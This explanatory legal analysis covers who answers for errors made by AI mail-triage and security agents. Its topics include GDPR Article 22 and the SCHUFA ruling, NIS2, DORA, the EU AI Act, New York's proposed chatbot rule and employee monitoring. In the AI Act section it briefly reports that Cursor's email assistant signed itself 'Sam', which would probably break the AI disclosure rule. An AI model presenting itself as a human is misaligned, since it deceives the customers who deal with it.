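Many wrong decisions involve no false statement. Suppose a valve supplier emails a £5,000 invoice, and the software files the email as marketing because it mentions a new catalogue. Payment is due in 30 days, but nobody opens the email for 75 days.

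The payment is now 45 days late. Unless the contract provides another substantial remedy, British law lets the supplier charge interest at 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. If the base rate is 4%, the interest is

£5,000 × 12% × 45/365 = £74.

The supplier can also claim a fixed £70 for a debt of this size, so the error costs £144. EU law has similar rules but excuses a buyer who isn't responsible for the delay. A company would struggle to use this excuse if its own software had misfiled the invoice.

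If the contract sets no payment date, the 30 days in British law can run from when the buyer has notice of the amount. The company might argue that it had no notice until a person opened the email, but courts have rejected similar arguments. In *The Brimnes*, an English case from the 1970s, a shipowner sent a telex during office hours to withdraw a ship, and the notice took effect that day although nobody read it until the next morning. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2022 that an email between businesses arrives once it is available on the recipient's mail server during business hours, whether or not anyone opens it.

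This can matter far more than the interest. If the same email gave 60 days' notice that the supplier was ending its contract, the contract ended 15 days before anyone knew. Many contracts say where formal notices must go, and a notice sent elsewhere may be invalid. The company can protect itself by naming one address for notices, excluding it from the sorting software and having an employee read everything that arrives there.

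### What managers owe under NIS2 and DORA

EU law places some cyber-defence duties on managers personally. The NIS2 directive applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health care and machinery manufacturing. Their management bodies must approve and oversee security measures and take training. National law must make it possible to hold managers liable if the organisation breaks these rules. In Germany's version, managers who culpably neglect their duties owe compensation to their own company, not to its customers. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

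NIS2 also requires organisations to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. If an AI agent closes the only alert as harmless, the organisation could argue that it was unaware of the incident. But if its logs contained the evidence, investigators would ask why managers had let software close such alerts without anyone checking them.

DORA, an EU regulation for banks, insurers and other financial firms, has applied since January 2025. It makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for managing IT risks, and the firm remains fully responsible for complying when it buys a service from outside. Many regulators in the Cambridge survey took a similar view of AI.

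Neither law makes a manager liable for every missed attack. The duty is to approve and oversee, so a manager who asked for test results and limited what the software could shut down is in a much stronger position than one who never asked. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) similarly argues from the German chatbot cases that a board needn't understand every output but must be able to control the system.

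A distributor of spare parts probably falls outside both laws, but its customers may be covered by NIS2, which requires them to manage risks from their suppliers. Those customers may therefore write similar duties into their contracts with the distributor.

### What vendor contracts leave out

A company that loses money because of its security software will usually seek compensation from the vendor. Standard contracts commonly exclude liability for lost profits and limit the vendor's total liability to about a year's fees. They also commonly state that the product may not detect every threat.

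Suppose the spare-parts company pays £60,000 a year under such a contract. If the software misses an attack that costs £500,000, the company must prove that the vendor broke a promise, which is difficult because the vendor never promised to catch every attack. Even if it succeeds, it recovers at most £60,000 and bears at least £440,000 itself. A mistaken shutdown of the order server costs £50,000, which is within the contract's £60,000 limit. But most of that loss is profit on missed orders, which the contract excludes, so the company may recover nothing.

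Courts sometimes set such terms aside. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a vendor's standard terms, although they often hold businesses to what they signed. In the United States, Delta Air Lines is seeking about $500 million from CrowdStrike over the July 2024 outage, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let its claim of gross negligence proceed. Insurance may cover part of a loss, but an insurer may refuse to pay if the company wrongly told it that an analyst reviews every alert.

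A company with little bargaining power could concentrate on asking for a higher limit for shutdowns that the software starts by itself, notice before the vendor changes the model, and access to the vendor's records after an incident.

### Tracing one error

Suppose the agent investigates the login made at 3.10 a.m. with the accounts clerk's password. It searches for her name in a firewall log that records only internet addresses, finds nothing and recommends closing the alert. An analyst accepts the recommendation after 90 seconds, and the intruder stays in the system. Five parties may have contributed to the wrong decision.

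| Party | Possible contribution | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Released a version that treats an empty search as reassuring | Version numbers, release dates and test results |
| Software vendor | Wrote the poor search and adopted the new version without testing it on attacks | Instructions to the model, searches, results and changes |
| Deployer | Never connected the login records to the agent | Data sources, permissions, thresholds and known gaps |
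| Manager | Assigned four analysts to 1,000 alerts a day | Staffing, targets, warnings from staff and approvals of risk |
| Reviewer | Accepted the recommendation | What the screen showed, the time spent and any reason given |

Each of these may be a cause, in that without it someone might have caught the intruder. To find out how much each mattered, investigators can replay the case and change one thing at a time. Because a language model may answer differently each time, they need to run each version repeatedly. If the old model escalates the alert in 18 of 20 runs and the new one in 3 of 20, the update made a large difference. If both models escalate it every time when they can search the login records, the company could have prevented the error by giving the model that access, whatever the vendor did.

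Such a replay is possible only if the vendors keep the old model available and the company has saved the agent's exact inputs. A summary the agent writes afterwards isn't enough, because it may leave out a failed search. All parties also need the same case number and synchronised clocks, or nobody can match their records.

The records matter less for a customer's claim than companies might expect. The court in Hamm held Aesthetify responsible without establishing what caused the false answers. But companies need the records to recover money from a vendor and to prevent the same error from happening again. A paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority examines how to divide responsibility among developers, platforms, deployers and users, but doesn't prescribe a single answer, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

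### How the reviewer gets the blame

Of the five parties, the reviewing analyst had the least control. The analyst didn't choose the model, write the search, connect the logs or set the workload. But the analyst's decision is often the easiest to find, because the system records a name, a time and a click on "accept". If the company kept no record of the model's version or the failed search, its investigators will probably trace the error no further than the analyst.

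Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who chose it. The Detroit face-recognition case is similar.

Reviewers can still be at fault, for instance if they had time to check an alert and didn't open it. A company can test whether the fault lies with the reviewer by mixing the same alert into the queues of ten other analysts who have the same screen and workload. If five of them also accept the recommendation, disciplining the original reviewer will do little to prevent the next error. The company should also keep every request for more time or better data, including those that managers refused, because these may be the reviewer's only evidence that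 someone else could have prevented the mistake.

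## The right to be told, to object and to reach a person

A borrower whose letter waits in the wrong queue, or an employee whose account the software has locked, may want to know that software was involved, object to what it did and have a person look again, rather than receive compensation. In Europe, their rights to these things depend largely on whether the software made a decision about a person. Data protection law doesn't protect companies, so the factory that ordered the pump seals has no such rights, but the accounts clerk does, and so does a sole trader who ordered the same seals.

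### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. As the law firm TLT explains, a company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

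A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and an employee sign the decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it explained its method only in outline and kept the weightings secret. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because the bank chose whether to lend.

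The CJEU held that the score was itself a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, for two main reasons. First, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU took this finding of fact from the German court's description. Second, the applicant would have less protection if only the bank had made a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the logic behind the score to her, and the bank generally couldn't because, as the law firm Matheson notes, it doesn't have the information.

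Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling as covering cases in which people take part but nearly always follow the score, which should concern a service desk whose employees accept almost every label. But the court set no percentage threshold, and employees may agree often because they checked the labels and found them correct. A test with planted errors would show whether they also accept most of the wrong labels. If they do, the software is in effect making the decisions.

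Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says the SCHUFA ruling extends Article 22 to businesses that supply scores. A vendor of mail software is usually in a different position from SCHUFA, which calculated scores for its own business. The deployer decides why to score its mail and what to do with the results, so if the customer is owed an explanation, the deployer will usually have to give it.

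*Subchapter T* of New York City's rules, published by American Legal Publishing, sets out a more detailed test for software used in hiring and promotion. The test covers an employer that relies solely on a score, tag or ranking, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A company could ask the same questions about its refund process, although the test doesn't apply to customer mail.

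### A complaint, a refund and a locked account

Suppose a borrower writes to tell his lender that he has lost his job, needs to pause his repayments and has twice been promised a call that never came. The software gives the letter a low urgency score and puts it in a queue with a 12-day wait. After seven days, the lender's system passes the debt to a collection agency.

The delay did the same harm as a refusal, although the software didn't refuse anything. This makes the lender's possible defence, that every letter has to wait until a person decides, much weaker than it would be for a catalogue request, where it is a good answer. If staff always work through the queue in the software's order, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case supports treating the low score as the decision, though it is unclear whether a court would go that far.

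A rejected refund is easier to classify. If the software refuses the sole trader's claim for £1,240 and nobody reviews the refusal, the software has made the decision without human involvement. The remaining question is whether the effect is significant. In their guidance, European data protection authorities consider the effect on the person's circumstances, so £1,240 might well count for a sole trader, while £30 rarely would. A company can avoid most of the difficulty by letting the software approve refunds but sending any substantial refusal to an employee, since customers seldom contest approvals.

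Locking the clerk's account for an hour after an anomaly alert probably doesn't affect her enough for Article 22 to apply. Losing an account permanently can be much more serious. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged possible fraud. The drivers could no longer earn money through the app. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. It ordered the company to explain the decisions.

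### The UK's rules after the 2025 Act

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. EU law prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies, but UK law now generally permits them with safeguards. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

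Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as the health information that hardship letters often contain. If the borrower mentions depression and the software uses this to refuse him a payment pause, the lender would need his explicit consent or a specific legal justification.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't set a minimum review time or list what a reviewer must read, but ministers can add detail through regulations.

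An employee would probably pass this test if they open the order, read the customer's message and can pay the refund, but probably not if they approve 60 refund refusals an hour, see only the software's recommendation and can't authorise a payment.

The CJEU gave the SCHUFA ruling after Brexit, so UK courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it. A British lender could therefore still argue that a score or a queue position is only preparation for a decision.

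### Labels that start a deadline

Some messages create legal duties however the software labels them. The definition of a complaint used by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers any oral or written expression of dissatisfaction about a financial service, justified or not, that alleges actual or possible financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The customer doesn't have to use the word "complaint" or sound angry.

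A borrower might write, "You seem to have taken my payment twice, and now I can't cover the rent. Could someone look into this?" A classifier could reasonably label this as a payment query. Under the FCA's definition it is also a complaint, so the lender must acknowledge it promptly and investigate. Within eight weeks of receiving it, the lender must either send a final response or explain the delay and say that the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes for free. For complaints about payment services, such as a bank transfer, the limit is normally 15 business days. A simpler procedure applies if the lender resolves the complaint by the end of the third business day.

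Suppose a lender receives 200 complaints every working day and its classifier recognises 95% of them. The other ten go into ordinary queues each day. Over eight weeks, nobody tracks the deadlines for 400 complaints, unless staff notice them while answering what they think are queries. The company should therefore measure recall for complaints separately and include politely worded complaints in its test sample.

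Some of the spare-parts company's mail also triggers legal deadlines, even though the company isn't a financial firm. If a sole trader asks, "What information do you have about me?", the company normally has one month to answer under data protection law, even if the message doesn't mention that law. Since June 2026, UK organisations have also had to acknowledge complaints about their use of personal data within 30 days.

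### The welfare department's letters

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, receives over 20,000 letters a day, some from people who are seriously ill or can't afford food. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the DWP used software to read these letters and flag the people who seemed most vulnerable, so that staff could reach them sooner. Letters that might once have waited weeks could get attention within a day.

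The people who wrote the letters were not told of their involvement. According to the Guardian, an internal assessment concluded that claimants didn't need to know, although the letters could contain medical information, bank details and facts about people's children. The charity Turn2us objected to this secrecy.

The department had a good reason to use the software, because reading letters in order of arrival can also harm people. The software only flagged letters, and staff dealt with them. But a person whose letter isn't flagged keeps waiting, and can't ask for another look without knowing that the system exists. Data protection law requires organisations to tell people in general terms what they do with personal data. The more specific duty to disclose automated decision-making applies only if the ranking counts as a significant decision. The uncertainty about the borrower's place in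 the queue therefore also affects what the department has to tell claimants.

A notice on the department's letters could explain that software looks for signs of urgent need, list a phone number for anyone who can't wait, and invite people to state any immediate danger at the top of their own letters. Some people would exaggerate, but staff already check the flagged letters, which could limit the problem.

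### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act puts its most demanding duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency calls. Sorting ordinary customer mail isn't on the list. Even in a listed area, the Act exempts software that only performs a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. The preamble's examples of such tasks include sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicate applications, which closely resemble mail triage.

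The spare-parts company's mailbox also receives job applications. Forwarding them to the personnel department is probably just sorting, but software that filters or ranks the applicants is high-risk.

The list covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, but the preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An anomaly detector that monitors a water company's computer network would therefore normally fall outside this category. Software that also controls water pressure to prevent an accident might be covered.

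The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the digital omnibus postponed them. The table shows how the Act treats five uses as of December 2026.

| Use of AI | Treatment under the Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting customer mail by subject | Not high-risk | No high-risk duties |
| Filtering or ranking job applicants | High-risk | From 2 December 2027 |
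| Detecting intruders, with no other purpose | Normally not high-risk | No high-risk duties |
| Monitoring and evaluating employees' behaviour | High-risk | From 2 December 2027 |
| Talking to customers through a chatbot | Must disclose that it is AI | Since 2 August 2026 |

The postponement didn't affect the rule in the last row, which requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is usually the vendor, but a company that has a chatbot built and runs it under its own name can also be the provider. An email assistant that signs itself "Sam", as Cursor's did in 2025, would probably break this rule today.

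The duty to inform people doesn't cover software that sorts messages without replying to them. So a customer learns about the chatbot that replies to her, but not about the classifier that marks her complaint as routine, even though the classifier may do her more harm.

The Act's rules on emotion recognition also don't apply to ranking emails by sentiment, because they cover only biometric data, such as a face or voice. A system that measured anger in customers' voices on the phone would be high-risk. Measuring employees' emotions that way has been illegal since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

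### New York's proposed customer-service rule

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule against customer-service "doom loops", in which customers can't get past an automated system. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city if technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. Automated systems would have to help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner". The law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* adds that failing to tell consumers at the start that they aren't dealing with a person would be a deceptive trade practice. The rule would cover old phone menus as well as AI.

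*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that under the draft rule, the city would presume a violation if a company offered no way to reach a person, though the company could try to show otherwise. The route to a person should take a single step, such as pressing 0, and include an estimated wait. Customers would not have an absolute right to talk to someone, however. If nobody is available or the wait is unreasonably long, the company could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a callback with a stated time for the answer.

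Companies would also have to compile figures at least once a year, including how many automated conversations were resolved without a transfer to a person and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure helps to check the first. If a company reports that its chatbot resolved 9,000 of 10,000 conversations, but 3,000 came from people who had used it in the previous three days, many of the earlier conversations probably resolved nothing.

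The city bases its case partly on money that customers can't get back. It cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one, and companies would also owe restitution to the people they harmed. How well the fines deter companies would depend on how the city counts violations. A company whose chatbot mishandled 1,000 conversations would be fined almost $3.5 million if each conversation were a separate violation, but only $525 if the faulty chatbot counted as one violation.

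Davy (2026) reports in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* that Klestoff, a lawyer at ZwillGen, expects companies to keep automating but to save less money because they will need more workforce planning. If 300 customers a day ask for a person and each conversation takes eight minutes, the company needs 40 hours of staff time a day, or about six employees, before allowing for peak hours.

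The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has objected to a separate group of AI bills before the City Council. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) warns that the bills' broad definitions could cover routine customer-service tools, and that companies can't prepare for standards nobody has yet defined. Companies could also make the second objection to the rule's "reasonable and timely" standard for help. The objection is weaker against the fairly specific requirements to disclose the use of a machine and offer a one-step route to a person.

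The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, and the rule was not in force at the start of December. Sundaram reports that its start date will depend partly on the number of public comments, and that companies will then get a transition period. From 1 January 2027, people in California will have a right to reach a human agent within 15 minutes or to schedule a conversation within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica.

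Neither approach would help the factory with the wrong pump seals much, at least in New York, where the consumer protection law covers goods and services for personal or household use. A business customer has to negotiate a contract that lets it reach a person.

### Staff monitored by security tools

An employee who dislikes how her employer's security software affects her can't leave as easily as a customer can. The preamble to the EU's GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest, so a company doesn't normally need employees' consent to monitor for intruders. But it must tell them what it collects and why, and limit the monitoring to what is necessary and proportionate.

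The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases from 46 countries, considered these limits in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* in 2017. An employer had read an engineer's messages on an account he had opened for work, including messages to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of company systems, which it had banned. But the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the employer had warned him in advance that it might read the content of his messages, or whether it could have used less intrusive methods. The European court found that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence.

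Security profiles also raise the problem of reuse. A company that collects login times to detect stolen passwords can't simply give them to a manager who wants to check when staff start work. The AI Act will make such reuse riskier from December 2027. A company that repurposes an intrusion detector to evaluate its staff could take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, and it would have to inform the employees and their representatives before using it. In Germany, employee-elected works councils already have a say before an employer introduces technology capable of monitoring behaviour or performance.

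When an employer relies on its legitimate interests to process personal data, the GDPR also lets employees object for reasons relating to their own situation, and the employer must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The clerk who works at night because she cares for a parent has such a reason to object to being compared with her colleagues. The company probably has compelling reasons to keep checking her account for intruders, but it could compare her activity only with her own past, which would also reduce the false alarms.

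### Explaining a flag without helping an intruder

Suppose the software locks the clerk's account at 3.10 a.m. and emails her that "You uploaded more than 300 MB between midnight and 6 a.m." An intruder reading her mail would learn that 290 MB might not have triggered the lock. But if the message mentioned only "suspicious activity" and she had made the upload herself, she would not know what to contest.

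In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on secrecy about credit scores in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. If the agency considered some details a trade secret, it had to give them to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

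The case concerned automated decisions under Article 22, so it may not cover a one-hour lock, but a company can adopt a similar division. It could tell the clerk which session caused the lock, what the software found unusual in general terms and who can review the lock, while disclosing the exact threshold only to someone independent of the security team, such as its data protection officer. UK law also lets organisations withhold information to the extent that disclosing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. That may justify withholding the 300 MB limit, but it doesn't justify refusing to discuss the lock at all.

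The company should first confirm that it is talking to the clerk and not an intruder. An analyst can call her on the number in her personnel record and ask where she was at 3.10 a.m. before describing what the software detected. If she was working, she can explain the upload and get her account back. If she was asleep, the company can remove the intruder from the network before giving her an explanation.

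Employers may be tempted to cite security to avoid an embarrassing explanation. Uber argued that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets, but the Amsterdam court found that this concern didn't outweigh the drivers' interest in knowing why they had lost their accounts. A security team that withholds a detail should be able to explain how an intruder could use it, and should set a date to reconsider the decision.
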